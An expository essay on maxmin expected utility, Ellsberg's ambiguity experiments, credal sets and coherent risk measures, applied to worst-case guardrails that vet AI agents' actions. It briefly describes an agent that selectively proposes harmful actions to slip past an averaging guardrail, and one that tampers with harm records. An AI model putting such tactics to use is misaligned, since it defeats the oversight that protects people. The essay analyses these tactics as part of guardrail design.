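# Maxmin expected utility and ambiguity aversion as foundations for cautious risk bounds

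## Cautious risk bounds and expected utility theory

A cautious risk bound is an upper estimate of the probability that an action will do harm. It suits cases where several models of the world fit the available data but disagree about how dangerous the action is. The decision rule takes the highest probability of harm that any plausible model gives and forbids the action if that probability exceeds a fixed limit. Decision theorists have studied rules of this kind since the early 1960s, mostly as accounts of how people choose, or should choose, when they do not know the odds. In AI safety, the same rule has appeared as the core of a guardrail, a filter that checks each action an AI system proposes and rejects those the rule forbids.

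### The rule and its guarantee

*Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, by Yoshua Bengio, gives an informal version of a cautious risk bound. An AI should not take an action if any hypothesis that still has a high probability given the data predicts that the action would cause major harm, such as the death of humans. The correct hypothesis is among these plausible ones, so if the action is dangerous, at least one of them predicts the harm. If a thorough search finds no such prediction, the AI may take the action.

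A lot hangs on the word "plausible" here. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, replaced it with something one can compute, at least in principle. They start from a list of models (they call them theories), each of which gives a probability to every possible observation and to harm. Each model has a prior weight, its probability before any data arrive, and Bayes' rule turns prior weights into posterior weights:

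posterior weight of m ∝ prior weight of m × probability of the data under m

A model counts as plausible if its posterior weight is not too small beside the weights of the models ranked above it, and the cut-off is the plausibility threshold η. For a proposed action the guardrail then computes

worst-case bound = max P(harm | m, action), over all plausible models m

and rejects the action if this bound exceeds the rejection threshold c.

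Their illustration is a committee of wise people. Each member holds a different theory of the world, all the theories fit the data equally well, and one member is right, though nobody knows which. Averaging the members' estimates of how likely an action is to cause harm, with equal weights, works well enough when the majority agrees with the correct member, but it can fail badly when that member is in the minority. Using the highest estimate avoids this problem, since it cannot be lower than the correct member's. In practice, however, the members are not equally wise, and a committee large enough to be sure of including the right person will probably also include somebody who expects disaster from everything. The posterior weights and the cut-off are meant to address these problems.

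Let δ be the acceptable chance of failure. Bengio and colleagues prove that if η is smaller than δ times the prior weight of the true model, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the rule's worst-case bound never falls below the true probability of harm for any action as the data come in.

The proof tracks the reciprocal of the true model's posterior weight. When the true model generates the data, this reciprocal never rises in expectation, like the price of a stock that nobody can expect to profit from holding. If such a stock had more than a δ chance of ever reaching 1/δ times its initial price, a buyer could sell at that point and profit on average, which is a contradiction. So the reciprocal grows by a factor of 1/δ with probability at most δ. Equivalently, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true model's posterior weight never drops below δ times its prior weight. In that case, if the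 threshold η is below that level, the true model always stays in the plausible set, and the maximum risk over the set is at least the risk under the true model.

This proof does not require the observations to be independent draws from a fixed distribution. This matters because an agent that learns keeps changing what it does and therefore what it observes. When the draws are independent, the posterior concentrates on the true model and a simpler rule works. The rule selects the model with the largest product of posterior weight and harm probability, and after enough data, that model's harm probability will be at least as high as the true one. However, the theorem includes no bound on how much data is needed, so the operators of a guardrail could not tell whether they had collected enough.

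It is hard to be sure that η meets the condition, because nobody knows the prior weight of the true model outside toy cases where every model starts with the same weight. If the true model started with a prior weight of 0.01 and δ is 0.05, then η must be below 0.0005. But Bengio suggests a prior that halves a model's weight for each extra bit in its description. A true model that needs only 20 bits would then start at roughly one in a million, so η would have to be below about five in a hundred million. If the true model is not on the list, the guarantee does not hold. Lowering η makes the condition more likely to be met, but it also lets in more models, some of which will assign a high probability of harm to harmless actions. Bengio and colleagues list this overcautiousness first among their open problems, and in their small simulation a guardrail with η close to zero rejected almost every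 action.

Data won't necessarily shorten the list either. The same paper describes two models that differ only in whether the harm variable means that harm has occurred or that somebody has recorded harm as having occurred. While the recording works properly, both models predict the same observations, so the ratio of their weights stays at its prior value. They diverge only when the record fails, for instance because an AI agent has tampered with it. If η is low enough, both models remain plausible, and if the first treats tampering as a harm, the guardrail has a chance to block even the first attempt.

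The rule is part of a larger plan for a "Scientist AI", which Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. This system would explain data and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals of its own. One of its intended uses is to vet the actions of AI agents that people do not fully trust. In July 2026, LawZero, a Montréal nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, published a formal safety case for the design, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. In it, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue that under certain assumptions training is very unlikely to produce a predictor with dangerous hidden aims.

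### The three-model example

The three-model example, which uses invented numbers, illustrates the disagreement. An AI agent proposes an action. Three models, A, B and C, fit the data well enough to count as plausible, and the rejection threshold c is 0.05.

| Model | Posterior weight | Probability of harm | Weight × probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.006 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.006 |
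| C | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.020 |

The last column adds up to 0.032, the average probability of harm. A guardrail that uses the average permits the action, since 0.032 is below 0.05. The worst-case bound is 0.20, and a guardrail that uses it rejects the action.

The averaging guardrail is sensitive to model C, which holds a tenth of the posterior weight and supplies five eighths of the average. If C's weight rose to about 0.2, with A and B still sharing the rest two to one, the average would reach the threshold and the verdict would flip. The worst-case guardrail is less sensitive in one respect. Once C is in the plausible set, the result doesn't depend on whether C's weight is 0.1 or 0.9, or on what A and B predict, so long as they predict less than 0.20.

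### States, acts and utilities

In expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty, a state is a full description of whatever the decision maker is uncertain about. An act is an option, described by the consequence it has in each state. The three-model example needs only two states, one in which the action would cause harm and one in which it would not. Permitting the action is an act that leads to harm in the first state and to some benefit in the second. Rejecting it is a constant act, because nothing happens in either state. A, B and C are three different probability distributions over the two states.

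Utility is a number that measures how good a consequence is for the person choosing. The expected utility of an act f is the average of the utilities it might bring, weighted by the probabilities p(s) of the states:

EU(f) = Σ p(s) · u(f(s)), summed over all states s

Under expected utility theory, the decision maker should choose the act with the highest expected utility. Suppose the benefit has utility 1, nothing happening has utility 0 and the harm has utility −19. If harm has probability p, permitting the action has expected utility (1 − p) − 19p, or 1 − 20p, which is positive exactly when p is below 0.05. The threshold c = 0.05 can therefore be read as the limit for someone who thinks the harm is nineteen times as bad as the benefit is good. Permitting the action has expected utility 0.80 under model A, 0.60 under B and −3.00 under C. The average weighted by the posterior is 0.36, so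 an expected utility maximiser who accepts the posterior weights permits the action.

All of this takes the probabilities and utilities as given. Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) derives both from a person's preferences between acts. If these preferences obey a handful of axioms, then there is exactly one probability distribution over the states, together with a utility function, such that the person always prefers the act with the higher expected utility, even if they have never thought about probabilities. In Savage's setting the consequences are plain outcomes, such as a sum of money or a spoiled omelette, and every probability has to be derived from the person's choices. The derivation needs a lot of technical apparatus, including a set of states that can be divided as finely as one likes.

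Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann, in "A Definition of Subjective Probability" (1963), found a simpler approach by including known odds from the start. In their setting, the consequence of an act in a given state is a lottery with known odds. The usual example combines a horse race with a roulette wheel. The state is which horse wins, for which there are no official odds, and the prize for holding a ticket on the winner is a spin of the wheel, whose odds everyone knows. A finite number of states is now enough. The setting also allows mixtures of acts, where λf + (1 − λ)g gives, in each state, the lottery of f with probability λ and the lottery of g otherwise. Theorists of ambiguity have mostly preferred this setting because it includes both known and unknown odds.

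### The sure-thing principle and the independence axiom

The central axiom in Savage's system is the sure-thing principle, which holds that states in which two acts have the same outcome should not affect the choice between them. For example, two travel insurance policies might pay the same if the flight leaves on time and differ only in what they pay for a delay. Someone who prefers the first policy should still prefer it if both insurers change the on-time payment by the same amount, because a payment that is the same under both policies gives no reason to choose between them.

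Anscombe and Aumann's counterpart is the independence axiom. For any acts f, g and h, and any λ above 0 and up to 1,

f is at least as good as g if and only if λf + (1 − λ)h is at least as good as λg + (1 − λ)h.

Suppose someone tosses a coin, and on tails you get h whatever you choose. The independence axiom requires you to choose between f and g for heads just as you would without the coin. A preference ranking can be represented by expected utility with a single probability distribution if and only if it satisfies independence and these other conditions: it is complete, transitive and continuous, it ranks one act at least as high as another whenever the first is at least as good in every state, and it contains at least one strict preference.

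The sure-thing principle follows from independence. Let f and g be acts that agree outside some event E, and let f′ and g′ be the acts obtained from f and g by replacing their common part outside E with a different common part. Suppose f is at least as good as g. By independence, ½f + ½f′ is at least as good as ½g + ½f′, which is the same act, state by state, as ½f + ½g′. So ½f + ½f′ is at least as good as ½f + ½g′, and applying independence again shows that f′ is at least as good as g′.

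In the expected utility formula, the principle holds because common terms cancel. When two acts have the same outcome in a state, that state adds the same term to both sums, since p(s) is the same for both acts. A worst-case rule has no fixed p(s). It evaluates each act with the plausible model that gives that act the lowest expected utility, and a change in the outcomes the acts share can change which model that is. The common terms then need not cancel, so changing a payment that both acts make can reverse the preference between them.

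### Why not simply average?

Decision theorists distinguish risk, where the probabilities are known, from ambiguity, where they are not. A bet on a roulette wheel involves risk, while a bet on horses one has never seen run involves ambiguity, at least until one settles on one's own odds. In the three-model example, each model taken alone describes a risk. If C is true, for instance, the chance of harm is 0.20. Uncertainty about which model is true can be treated as either risk or ambiguity. A Bayesian treats the posterior weights as ordinary probabilities and uses them to average the models' chances of harm, which gives 0.032. This leaves no ambiguity, so the Bayesian treats the action like a gamble with a known 0.032 chance of harm.

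This is awkward for the worst-case rule, because the guardrail of Bengio and colleagues already has a posterior over models. It uses the posterior weights to choose which models to consider, then ignores the weights when it takes the worst case among those models. The guardrail has more to go on than someone with no idea how likely the models are, who might have little choice but to look at the worst one.

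The writings on the Scientist AI do not settle whether to use the average or the maximum probability of harm. In the 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues recommend that when two explanations fit the data equally well and one predicts harm, the system should estimate the marginal probability of harm, which is the average over both. Yet the guardrail in the same paper also raises a warning when harm is plausible under any reasonable interpretation of the safety goals, which sounds much more like a maximum. In *The Scientist AI* (2026), Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues have the system average across two equally supported theories, at least for prediction. The guardrail in the 2026 safety case also uses the average. It withholds an answer when releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm (the logarithm of p/(1 − p)) by a set amount compared with staying silent, and Bengio and colleagues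 take those odds from a predictor whose training target is the Bayesian posterior. Their theorem concerns a different danger. According to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the argument addresses hidden goals in the predictor and does not by itself cover one-off honest mistakes, whereas a minority model that turns out to be right is a problem even for a perfectly honest predictor.

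The guarantee establishes that the worst-case bound is seldom too low, but this does not by itself give a reason to prefer the maximum to the average. A guardrail that set every probability of harm to 1 would never underestimate it either, and nobody would want to use it. An expected utility maximiser can choose using the average probability of harm and does not need an upper bound on the true one.

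High stakes alone do not justify using the maximum either. If the harm is worse than nineteen times the benefit, an expected utility maximiser can assign it a lower utility. Once the harm is more than about thirty times the benefit, the threshold falls below 0.032, and a maximiser who uses the ordinary average also rejects the action, without violating the axioms. The worst-case rule builds caution into the probabilities instead, and it is not obvious why caution should go there.

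A more promising argument is that the posterior weights deserve less trust than the odds on a wheel. They depend on the prior, which depends on the language used to measure a model's length. Bengio and colleagues grant that the choice of language is an important question and that it remains open whether the Bayesian formalism is agnostic enough about the choice of theories. With another language, the weights in the three-model example might have been 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the average would have been 0.07, above the threshold. If the weights depend this much on the choice of language, it seems reasonable to hesitate before multiplying by them. The axioms don't allow for that hesitation, because anyone who accepts them must use the same probability distribution for every decision, while the worst-case rule may use model C for this action and model A for the next. Anyone who wants to act on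 the 0.20 therefore has to say which axiom to give up, and why.

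## Ambiguity and the Ellsberg choices

Critics of expected utility theory usually give up the sure-thing principle, mainly because of a few bets on coloured balls. Daniel Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) describes choices among such bets that many people make, and stand by on reflection, even though no assignment of probabilities can explain them.

### Ambiguity and risk aversion

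For Ellsberg, the ambiguity of an estimate depended on the amount and reliability of the information behind it and on whether the sources agreed. Ambiguity therefore comes in degrees, and a large amount of data doesn't remove it if the data conflict.

A risk-averse person prefers a sure $50 to a coin toss for $100, even though the coin's odds are known. An ambiguity-averse person prefers a bet with known odds to a comparable bet with unknown odds. Expected utility theory represents risk aversion through the utility function, since a second $50 may add less utility than the first, but it has no comparable way to represent ambiguity aversion.

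The two attitudes also seem separate in practice. Gandhi, Samek and Serrano-Padial (2021), in *Uncertainty and the Demand for Insurance*, surveyed a representative sample of US households and found that people who were more averse to risk tended to be less averse to uncertainty about the odds.

### Two urns

In Ellsberg's two-urn problem, one urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. The other holds 100 balls, all red or black, but you don't know the proportion. You win $100 if the ball you draw has the colour you bet on. Most people don't mind which colour they bet on, whichever urn they draw from. But many would rather draw from the known urn than the unknown one, both when they bet on red and when they bet on black.

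No assignment of probabilities is consistent with these choices. Red and black from the unknown urn would each need a probability below ½, but the two probabilities must add up to 1 because every ball is red or black. John Maynard Keynes published a version of this problem in 1921, in *A Treatise on Probability*.

Ellsberg reports that many people still choose the known urn when only 49 of its 100 balls are the colour they bet on, so they accept slightly worse odds in order to know them. Seeing a small sample from the unknown urn, such as one red ball and one black, makes them only a little less reluctant to bet on it.

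### Three colours

The three-colour problem uses only one urn and tests the sure-thing principle directly. The urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are black and the other 60 are red or yellow in unknown proportion. (In Ellsberg's own version, red is the known colour.) Someone draws one ball, and there are four possible bets.

| Bet | If black | If red | If yellow | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
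| Black | $100 | $0 | $0 | 1/3 |
| Red | $0 | $100 | $0 | between 0 and 2/3 |
| Black or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 | between 1/3 and 1 |
| Red or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 | 2/3 |

People usually bet on black rather than red, and on red-or-yellow rather than black-or-yellow. In both cases they choose the bet whose odds they know.

Suppose that someone who chooses this way is maximising expected utility with probabilities P(B), P(R) and P(Y). Let the $100 have utility 1 and nothing have utility 0, so that the expected utility of a bet is simply its probability of winning. Then:

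1. Preferring black to red means that P(B) > P(R).
2. Preferring red-or-yellow to black-or-yellow means that P(R) + P(Y) > P(B) + P(Y).
3. Subtracting P(Y) from both sides gives P(R) > P(B), which contradicts step 1.

The contradiction does not depend on the number of black balls or on how much the person likes money, as long as they prefer $100 to nothing. Risk aversion does not resolve it either, because the shape of the utility function makes no difference when there are only two prizes.

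The sure-thing principle comes in at step 3, which cancels the shared P(Y). The bets on black and on red both pay nothing if the ball is yellow. Raising that payment to $100 turns them into the bets on black-or-yellow and red-or-yellow. Under the sure-thing principle, this change should not affect which bet a person prefers, so anyone who prefers black to red must also prefer black-or-yellow to red-or-yellow.

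Adding a prize on yellow to both bets matters to people who make the usual choices, because it affects the two bets differently. It removes the ambiguity from the bet on black, since all sixty balls that aren't red now win and the chance of winning is exactly two thirds. It makes the bet on red ambiguous. A person who followed maxmin expected utility, ranking every bet by its lowest possible chance of winning, would make these same choices.

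### How people choose

Ellsberg gathered his evidence informally, by asking colleagues how they would choose between the bets. Paul Samuelson and Gérard Debreu followed the axioms, or said they would. Others violated them cheerfully, while Howard Raiffa violated them and felt guilty about it. Savage himself violated the sure-thing principle when Ellsberg last tested him, and wanted to keep his choices.

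Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Ellsberg*, tested the theories on much richer data, which Ahn and colleagues had collected for a 2014 paper. The experiment has the structure of the three-colour urn, with investments in place of bets. Each of 154 subjects made 50 choices, each time dividing a budget among three securities, each of which paid out in a different state. One state had a known probability of one third, and the other two shared the remaining two thirds in unknown proportion. Prices changed from round to round. A subject who bought equal amounts of the two securities with unknown odds was not exposed to ambiguity, since the payout was the same whichever of those two states occurred. One subject did almost exactly this in nearly every round.

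For each subject, Dembo and colleagues calculated how far the budgets would have to shrink before a theory could account for all 50 choices, with less shrinkage meaning a better fit. Their single-probability theory assigns one third to every state but does not require expected utility. Their multiple-model rule puts a weight of α on the worse of the two unknown outcomes and 1 − α on the better, so that α = ½ gives expected utility and a higher α means more aversion to ambiguity. The single-probability theory fitted better for 44.8% of the subjects and the multiple-model rule for 42.9%, and the two tied for the remaining 12.3%.

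A more flexible theory can fit the data better merely because it is flexible. To check, Dembo and colleagues simulated subjects who chose at random but were as consistent with a single probability distribution as the real ones. Allowing several distributions improved the fit more for the real subjects than for the simulated ones, which suggests that the ambiguity aversion is genuine.

Ambiguity aversion is also mild. The best-fitting α averaged just above one half and was below 0.65 for nearly everyone. At α = 1, where only the worse outcome counts, the rule fitted about as badly as at the opposite extreme of pure optimism.

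Subjects with a modest α may still be using worst-case reasoning, because the data cannot separate α from the range of probabilities a person considers. An α of 0.55, applied to every possible division of the two thirds, produces the same choices as a pure worst-case rule applied to a narrow range, in which each unknown state has a probability between 0.30 and about 0.37. The results do count against the idea that people typically prepare for the worst division the instructions allow.

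### Losses and small probabilities

In Ellsberg's problems people stand to gain something, and the chances are moderate. A guardrail deals with harm, which is a loss and usually unlikely. Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann (2015), in *Ambiguity Aversion is the Exception*, compared these situations within a single design. They had 501 subjects, each of whom faced only one of seven conditions. Four conditions involved either a gain of €20 or a loss of €20, with a chance of 50% or 10%. (Every subject started with €20 from the experimenters, so nobody in these conditions could lose their own money.)

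Subjects first picked a colour and then chose between two bags. One bag had a known share of winning or losing chips. The other held chips of two or ten possible colours in unknown proportions, and the colour the subject had picked decided the outcome. A list of further choices measured how strong each subject's preference was and identified those who were close to neutral.

| Condition | Chose unknown odds (all subjects) | Close to neutral | Chose unknown odds (neutral subjects excluded) |
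|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of gain | 38.9% | 62.9% | 15.4% |
| 50% chance of loss | 47.9% | 77.5% | 64.7% |
| 10% chance of gain | 57.7% | 70.2% | 71.4% |
| 10% chance of loss | 63.0% | 66.7% | 28.0% |

Most people in every condition were close to neutral toward ambiguity. The rest tended to avoid it when they faced an even chance of a gain or a small chance of a loss, and to seek it when they faced a small chance of a gain or an even chance of a loss. Baillon and Bleichrodt (2015), in *Testing Ambiguity Models through the Measurement of Probabilities for Gains and Losses*, found a similar fourfold pattern in bets on stock indices.

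The small chance of a loss is the condition closest to a guardrail's task, but its results are the hardest to interpret. Among all subjects, 63% chose the unknown odds, but among those who were not neutral, 72% chose the known odds. These results may be consistent, since an indifferent person's choice reveals nothing about their attitude, but the finding of aversion then rests on 25 people. Gandhi and colleagues offer some support from a larger sample, finding that uncertainty about the odds can greatly raise the demand for insurance, which people mostly buy against unlikely losses.

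Caution about unlikely losses need not come from a dislike of ambiguity. Dimmock, Kouwenberg and Wakker (2016), in *Ambiguity attitudes in a large representative sample*, found that people tend to treat unknown likelihoods as fifty-fifty and so give too much weight to extreme events. Inflating a small chance makes an unlikely loss look worse and an unlikely gain look better, so the same error could produce both caution about the loss and enthusiasm for the gain. To the extent that it does, people's caution about rare harms is a misjudgement of probability, and it would be odd to cite it in support of a deliberately cautious rule.

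There is also no single human attitude to ambiguity for the designers of a guardrail to copy. In *The Distribution of Ambiguity Attitudes*, von Gaudecker, Wogrolly and Zimpelmann (2022) used six waves of survey data on financial markets and climate change and found that attitudes differ widely between people but are stable over time. The survey chapter *Ambiguity attitudes* (Trautmann and van de Kuilen, 2015) reports mixed results on how well such measurements predict behaviour outside the laboratory.

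### Does thin evidence warrant caution?

The choices could be common and still be mistakes. Ellsberg's case for them starts from the thinness of the evidence. You might put the chance of red at one third simply because you have no reason to favour red over yellow. You might also arrive at one third after watching thousands of draws. Expected utility theory treats the two estimates alike. Ellsberg thought that a person with nothing but the guess could sensibly ask a further question, namely how bad the chances might be if the guess is wrong, and give the answer some weight. He proposed to score each bet as

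ρ × (best estimate) + (1 − ρ) × (worst reasonable estimate),

where ρ measures confidence in the best estimate. With ρ = ¼, black scores 1/3 and red 1/12, while black-or-yellow scores 5/12 and red-or-yellow 2/3, which gives the usual choices. As evidence accumulates, ρ rises towards 1 and the preference for known odds fades.

Ellsberg's reasoning supports something between the average and the worst-case bound. He did not recommend using the worst case alone, because that would ignore any evidence about the probabilities.

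He also pointed out that such a rule favours familiar courses of action, even when they may carry high risk, because their odds seem better known. In the three-model example, rejecting the action always has utility 0. But a real guardrail might block an untested medical treatment, and the consequences of going without it could be just as ambiguous as those of receiving it.

A Bayesian will object that the best estimate already includes the bad possibilities, each at its proper weight, so the rule counts them twice. Ellsberg imagines the cautious person replying that they would bet pennies on their best guess, but want to know more when the stakes are important. This reply is weak because the utilities already account for high stakes. To answer the objection, the cautious person would have to claim that confidence in an estimate matters separately from the estimate itself.

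Raiffa's experiments with students suggest a difficulty for that claim. If you are free to choose your colour in the two-urn problem, you can toss a coin to decide whether to bet on red or black from the unknown urn. If the share of red balls is r, your chance of winning is ½r + ½(1 − r), which is ½ whatever r is. This makes the unknown urn as good as the known one, so there seems to be little reason to pay extra to avoid it. Ellsberg's subjects could not do this, because he never let them choose both a colour and an urn freely. The operator of a guardrail can't do it either, because an action that may cause harm has no counterpart that is safe exactly when the action is dangerous.

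### When someone can rig the odds

*The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) argues that the Ellsberg choices are an understandable mistake. Outside the laboratory, people who offer you a bet often know something you don't, as a used-car dealer does, or can influence the result. It is sensible to be wary of unknown odds in such dealings, but people carry the habit into experiments where nobody can tamper with the urn.

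The habit would produce the usual choices in the three-colour problem. Suppose that whoever fills the urn wants to keep the $100 and knows which pair of bets you will face. If the pair is black and red, they put in no red balls, so black wins a third of the time and red never wins. If the pair is black-or-yellow and red-or-yellow, they put in no yellow balls, so black-or-yellow wins a third of the time and red-or-yellow wins two thirds of the time. You would then be maximising expected utility in both choices, but assuming a different urn in each.

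Al-Najjar and Weinstein cite a 2007 experiment by Yoram Halevy as evidence that ambiguity aversion is a mistake. It tested whether subjects could work out the overall odds of a compound lottery, in which the prize is a ticket for another lottery. Of those who could, 96% were indifferent to ambiguity, while 95% of those who could not were averse to it. This result is consistent with many kinds of confusion, and difficulty multiplying probabilities is different from suspicion.

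Suspicion may well be part of the explanation, but the results of Kocher and colleagues show that it can't be all of it. Their subjects chose a colour before they knew anything about the task, so the experimenters could not have stacked the bag against them. Aversion to ambiguity persisted when they faced an even chance of a gain. They could have been suspicious out of habit, even though suspicion had no use here. But a suspicious person should also expect a stacked bag when facing an even chance of a loss or a small chance of a gain, and in those conditions most of the subjects who weren't neutral preferred the unknown odds.

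Al-Najjar and Weinstein consider caution perfectly rational when an opponent really can manipulate the odds. An AI agent whose proposals go through a guardrail could be such an opponent, since it selects the actions and may have more information about their effects than the guardrail does.

Suppose, in the three-model example, that the agent wants to cause harm and knows which model is true. It always proposes the action if C is true, but only one time in ten if A or B is true. The proposal is then evidence for C, and Bayes' rule raises the weight of C from 0.1 to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1), or about 0.53. The average probability of harm rises from 0.032 to about 0.11, above the threshold of 0.05. If the agent proposes the action only when C is true, the average reaches 0.20, the same as the worst-case bound.

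So an averaging guardrail can reject the action too, without giving up any axiom, if its designers have allowed for what the agent knows and wants. Al-Najjar and Weinstein favour this approach, which treats the situation as a game and models the opponent. For an AI agent, however, the opponent's aims may be unknown. The worst-case rule doesn't require a model of those aims, but it does require the true danger to be among the plausible models. It also treats every action as though an adversary had selected it, even when the agent has no more information than the guardrail.

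Al-Najjar and Weinstein quote the economist Richard Zeckhauser's advice that investors who cannot assess the odds should consider how much they know compared with the party on the other side. By that test, the worst-case rule is better justified when a guardrail vets a capable agent's proposals than when it estimates the risk of a storm or a hardware fault.

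## Credal sets and worst-case probabilities

The worst-case bound depends entirely on which models the guardrail considers. Decision theorists call this collection a credal set, K, meaning the set of probability distributions that a decision maker treats as possible descriptions of the world. In the three-model example, K consists of A, B and C.

### Upper and lower probability

Each member of K gives an event its own probability. The highest of these is the event's upper probability and the lowest is its lower probability:

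upper probability of E = max P(E), over all P in K

lower probability of E = min P(E), over all P in K

| Model | Harm | No harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| B | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Lower probability | 0.01 | 0.80 |
| Upper probability | 0.20 | 0.99 |

The guardrail's worst-case bound is the upper probability of harm, 0.20. This equals one minus the lower probability of no harm, 0.80, because the model that assigns the highest probability to harm also assigns the lowest to no harm. A guardrail with a threshold of 0.05 therefore permits an action exactly when every plausible model assigns at least a 95% probability to no harm.

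The ordinary probabilities of harm and no harm add up to 1. Here the upper probabilities add up to 1.19 and the lower ones to 0.81, because the two numbers in each sum come from different models. Now suppose the harm is always a fire in models A and B and always a flood in model C. The upper probabilities are then 0.02 for a fire and 0.20 for a flood, which add up to 0.22, but the total probability of harm is at most 0.20 in every model. Adding separate upper bounds can therefore overstate the total risk but can't understate it.

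Adding mixtures of the models, to allow for the truth lying between them, changes neither bound, because an average always lies between the lowest and highest numbers that went into it. For example, a mixture that gives half the weight to A and half to C has a 0.105 probability of harm. Theorists usually include all the mixtures, which makes K convex. The Bayesian's figure of 0.032 also comes from a mixture, weighted by the posterior, so it can never exceed the worst-case bound as long as both calculations use the same models.

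### Sets, averages and error bars

Unlike a probability distribution over models, a credal set assigns no weights to its members. In Ellsberg's two-urn problem, the probability of drawing red is ½ for the known urn but could be anything from 0 to 1 for the unknown urn. A uniform distribution over the unknown urn's possible contents does not capture this difference, because it also gives red a probability of ½, and that is the only probability expected utility theory uses to evaluate a bet on one draw.

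A credal set also contains more than an error bar. Gilboa and Marinacci (2011), in *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm*, describe a couple, John and Lisa, both 70 and both smokers, who enter their medical details into five online calculators of heart disease risk. These were the results in May 2010:

| Calculator | John | Lisa | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayo Clinic | 25% | 11% | 14 |
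| National Cholesterol Education Program | 27% | 21% | 6 |
| American Heart Association | 25% | 11% | 14 |
| Medical College of Wisconsin | 53% | 27% | 26 |
| University of Maryland Heart Center | 50% | 27% | 23 |

If the five calculators form the credal set, John's risk lies between 25% and 53% and Lisa's between 11% and 27%. Every calculator gives John the higher risk, by at least 6 percentage points. The credal set retains this information, but the two ranges alone do not, because they overlap and so leave open the possibility that Lisa's risk is higher.

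Unlike error bars, which usually shrink as data accumulate, a credal set need not get smaller. Lim (2026), in *Partially Identified Ambiguity*, considers a policy whose effect researchers can study in one population but need to know in another. If the effect in the first population is 2 and the two effects may differ by up to 1, the effect in the second population could be anything from 1 to 3, however many people take part in the study.

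Even a complete list of upper and lower probabilities, with a pair for every event, can leave out information about the set of distributions. In another of Gilboa and Marinacci's examples, there are three states, and all you know is that state 2 is at least twice as likely as state 3. A bet that wins $1 in state 2 and loses $2 in state 3 then has an expected value of zero or more under every distribution in the set. The distribution that gives the states probabilities of 2/3, 0 and 1/3 isn't in the set, but it falls within the upper and lower probabilities of every event, and under it the bet loses 67 cents on average. *Credal Learning Theory* (2024), which applies credal sets to machine learning, starts from lower probabilities and takes all the distributions that never fall below them. If the lower probabilities themselves came from a set, this procedure can produce a larger set than the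 original. For a single yes-or-no harm, the upper and lower probabilities are enough, so the guardrail of Bengio and colleagues can use them without losing information. A guardrail that weighed harms of different sizes would need the set itself.

### The same formula from prices and from finance

The worst-case formula long predates its use in AI safety. Gilboa and Marinacci trace it to the economist Leonid Hurwicz in 1951, and researchers in at least two other fields have since derived it from their own axioms.

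The statistician Peter Walley started from the prices at which a person would trade a gamble. The lower prevision is the highest price they would pay for it, and the upper prevision is the lowest price at which they would sell it. Bruno de Finetti, whose theory Walley extended, had required these prices to be equal. If a ticket pays $1 when the action does harm, someone who uses the set A, B and C would buy it for up to 1 cent, sell it for 20 cents or more, and do neither at prices in between.

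Walley's main requirement is coherence, which rules out, among other things, prices that an opponent could turn into a certain loss. Suppose a person would sell the harm ticket for 20 cents and a matching ticket on no harm for 70. Anyone could buy both for 90 cents and collect $1 whatever happened. So the upper probabilities of harm and no harm must add up to at least 1. *Exchangeable lower previsions* (2008) sets out the lower envelope theorem: a person's buying prices are coherent if and only if they are the lowest expected values over some set of probability distributions.

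Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, reached the formula from finance. A risk measure ρ states how much cash someone would have to add to a financial position X to make it acceptable. They called a risk measure coherent if it satisfies four axioms, which look like this if one ignores interest:

- Adding a sure $100 to a position lowers its risk by $100.
- Multiplying a position by a positive number multiplies its risk by the same number.
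- If one position pays at least as much as another in every state, it is no riskier.
- The risk of two positions held together is at most the sum of their separate risks.

Every coherent risk measure is the largest expected loss over some set of distributions:

ρ(X) = max of the expected value of −X under P, over all P in K

The second and fourth axioms together make ρ the maximum of a collection of weighted sums over the states. The third axiom rules out negative weights, and the first requires the weights in each sum to add up to 1, so they are probabilities. For a position that loses $1 if harm occurs and nothing otherwise, ρ is the upper probability of harm in dollars, which is 20 cents in the three-model example.

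Pelessoni and Vicig (2001), in *Coherent Risk Measures and Upper Previsions*, proved that the two theories coincide. The risk of X is Walley's upper prevision of −X, the least a person would accept to take on X. They have in mind a regulator who decides whether someone else may take a risk and who may have to pay if it goes badly. A guardrail's operator is in roughly the same situation.

The fourth axiom excludes value-at-risk, a common measure defined as the smallest loss that a position has no more than a fixed probability, say 5%, of exceeding. If two independent loans each have a 4% chance of default, each has a value-at-risk of zero, but the pair has a positive value-at-risk because the chance that at least one defaults is 7.84%. A guardrail that compares each action's probability of harm with a fixed threshold has the same weakness. With a threshold of 0.05, it would permit two independent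 actions that each have a 0.04 chance of doing harm, even though the chance that at least one does harm is about 0.08.

Neither theory gives a reason to prefer a large set to a small one. The expected loss under a single distribution satisfies all four of the finance axioms, and de Finetti's single prices are coherent in Walley's sense, so an averaging guardrail would pass both tests. The axioms explain why a cautious evaluation should take the worst case over some set of distributions, but they don't determine which distributions belong in the set or whether it should contain more than one.

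### Which models belong in the set?

To choose the members of K, Bengio and colleagues rank the models by posterior weight and keep each model whose weight is at least η times the total weight of itself and all the models ranked above it.

| Model | Weight | Running total | Weight ÷ running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.33 |
| C | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

With η = 0.05, all three models stay in K and the bound is 0.20. With η = 0.2, C drops out and the bound falls to 0.02, below the threshold of 0.05, so the guardrail permits the action. The bound is also below the Bayesian average of 0.032, which still includes C, so a worst-case rule with a high η can be less cautious than Bayesian averaging.

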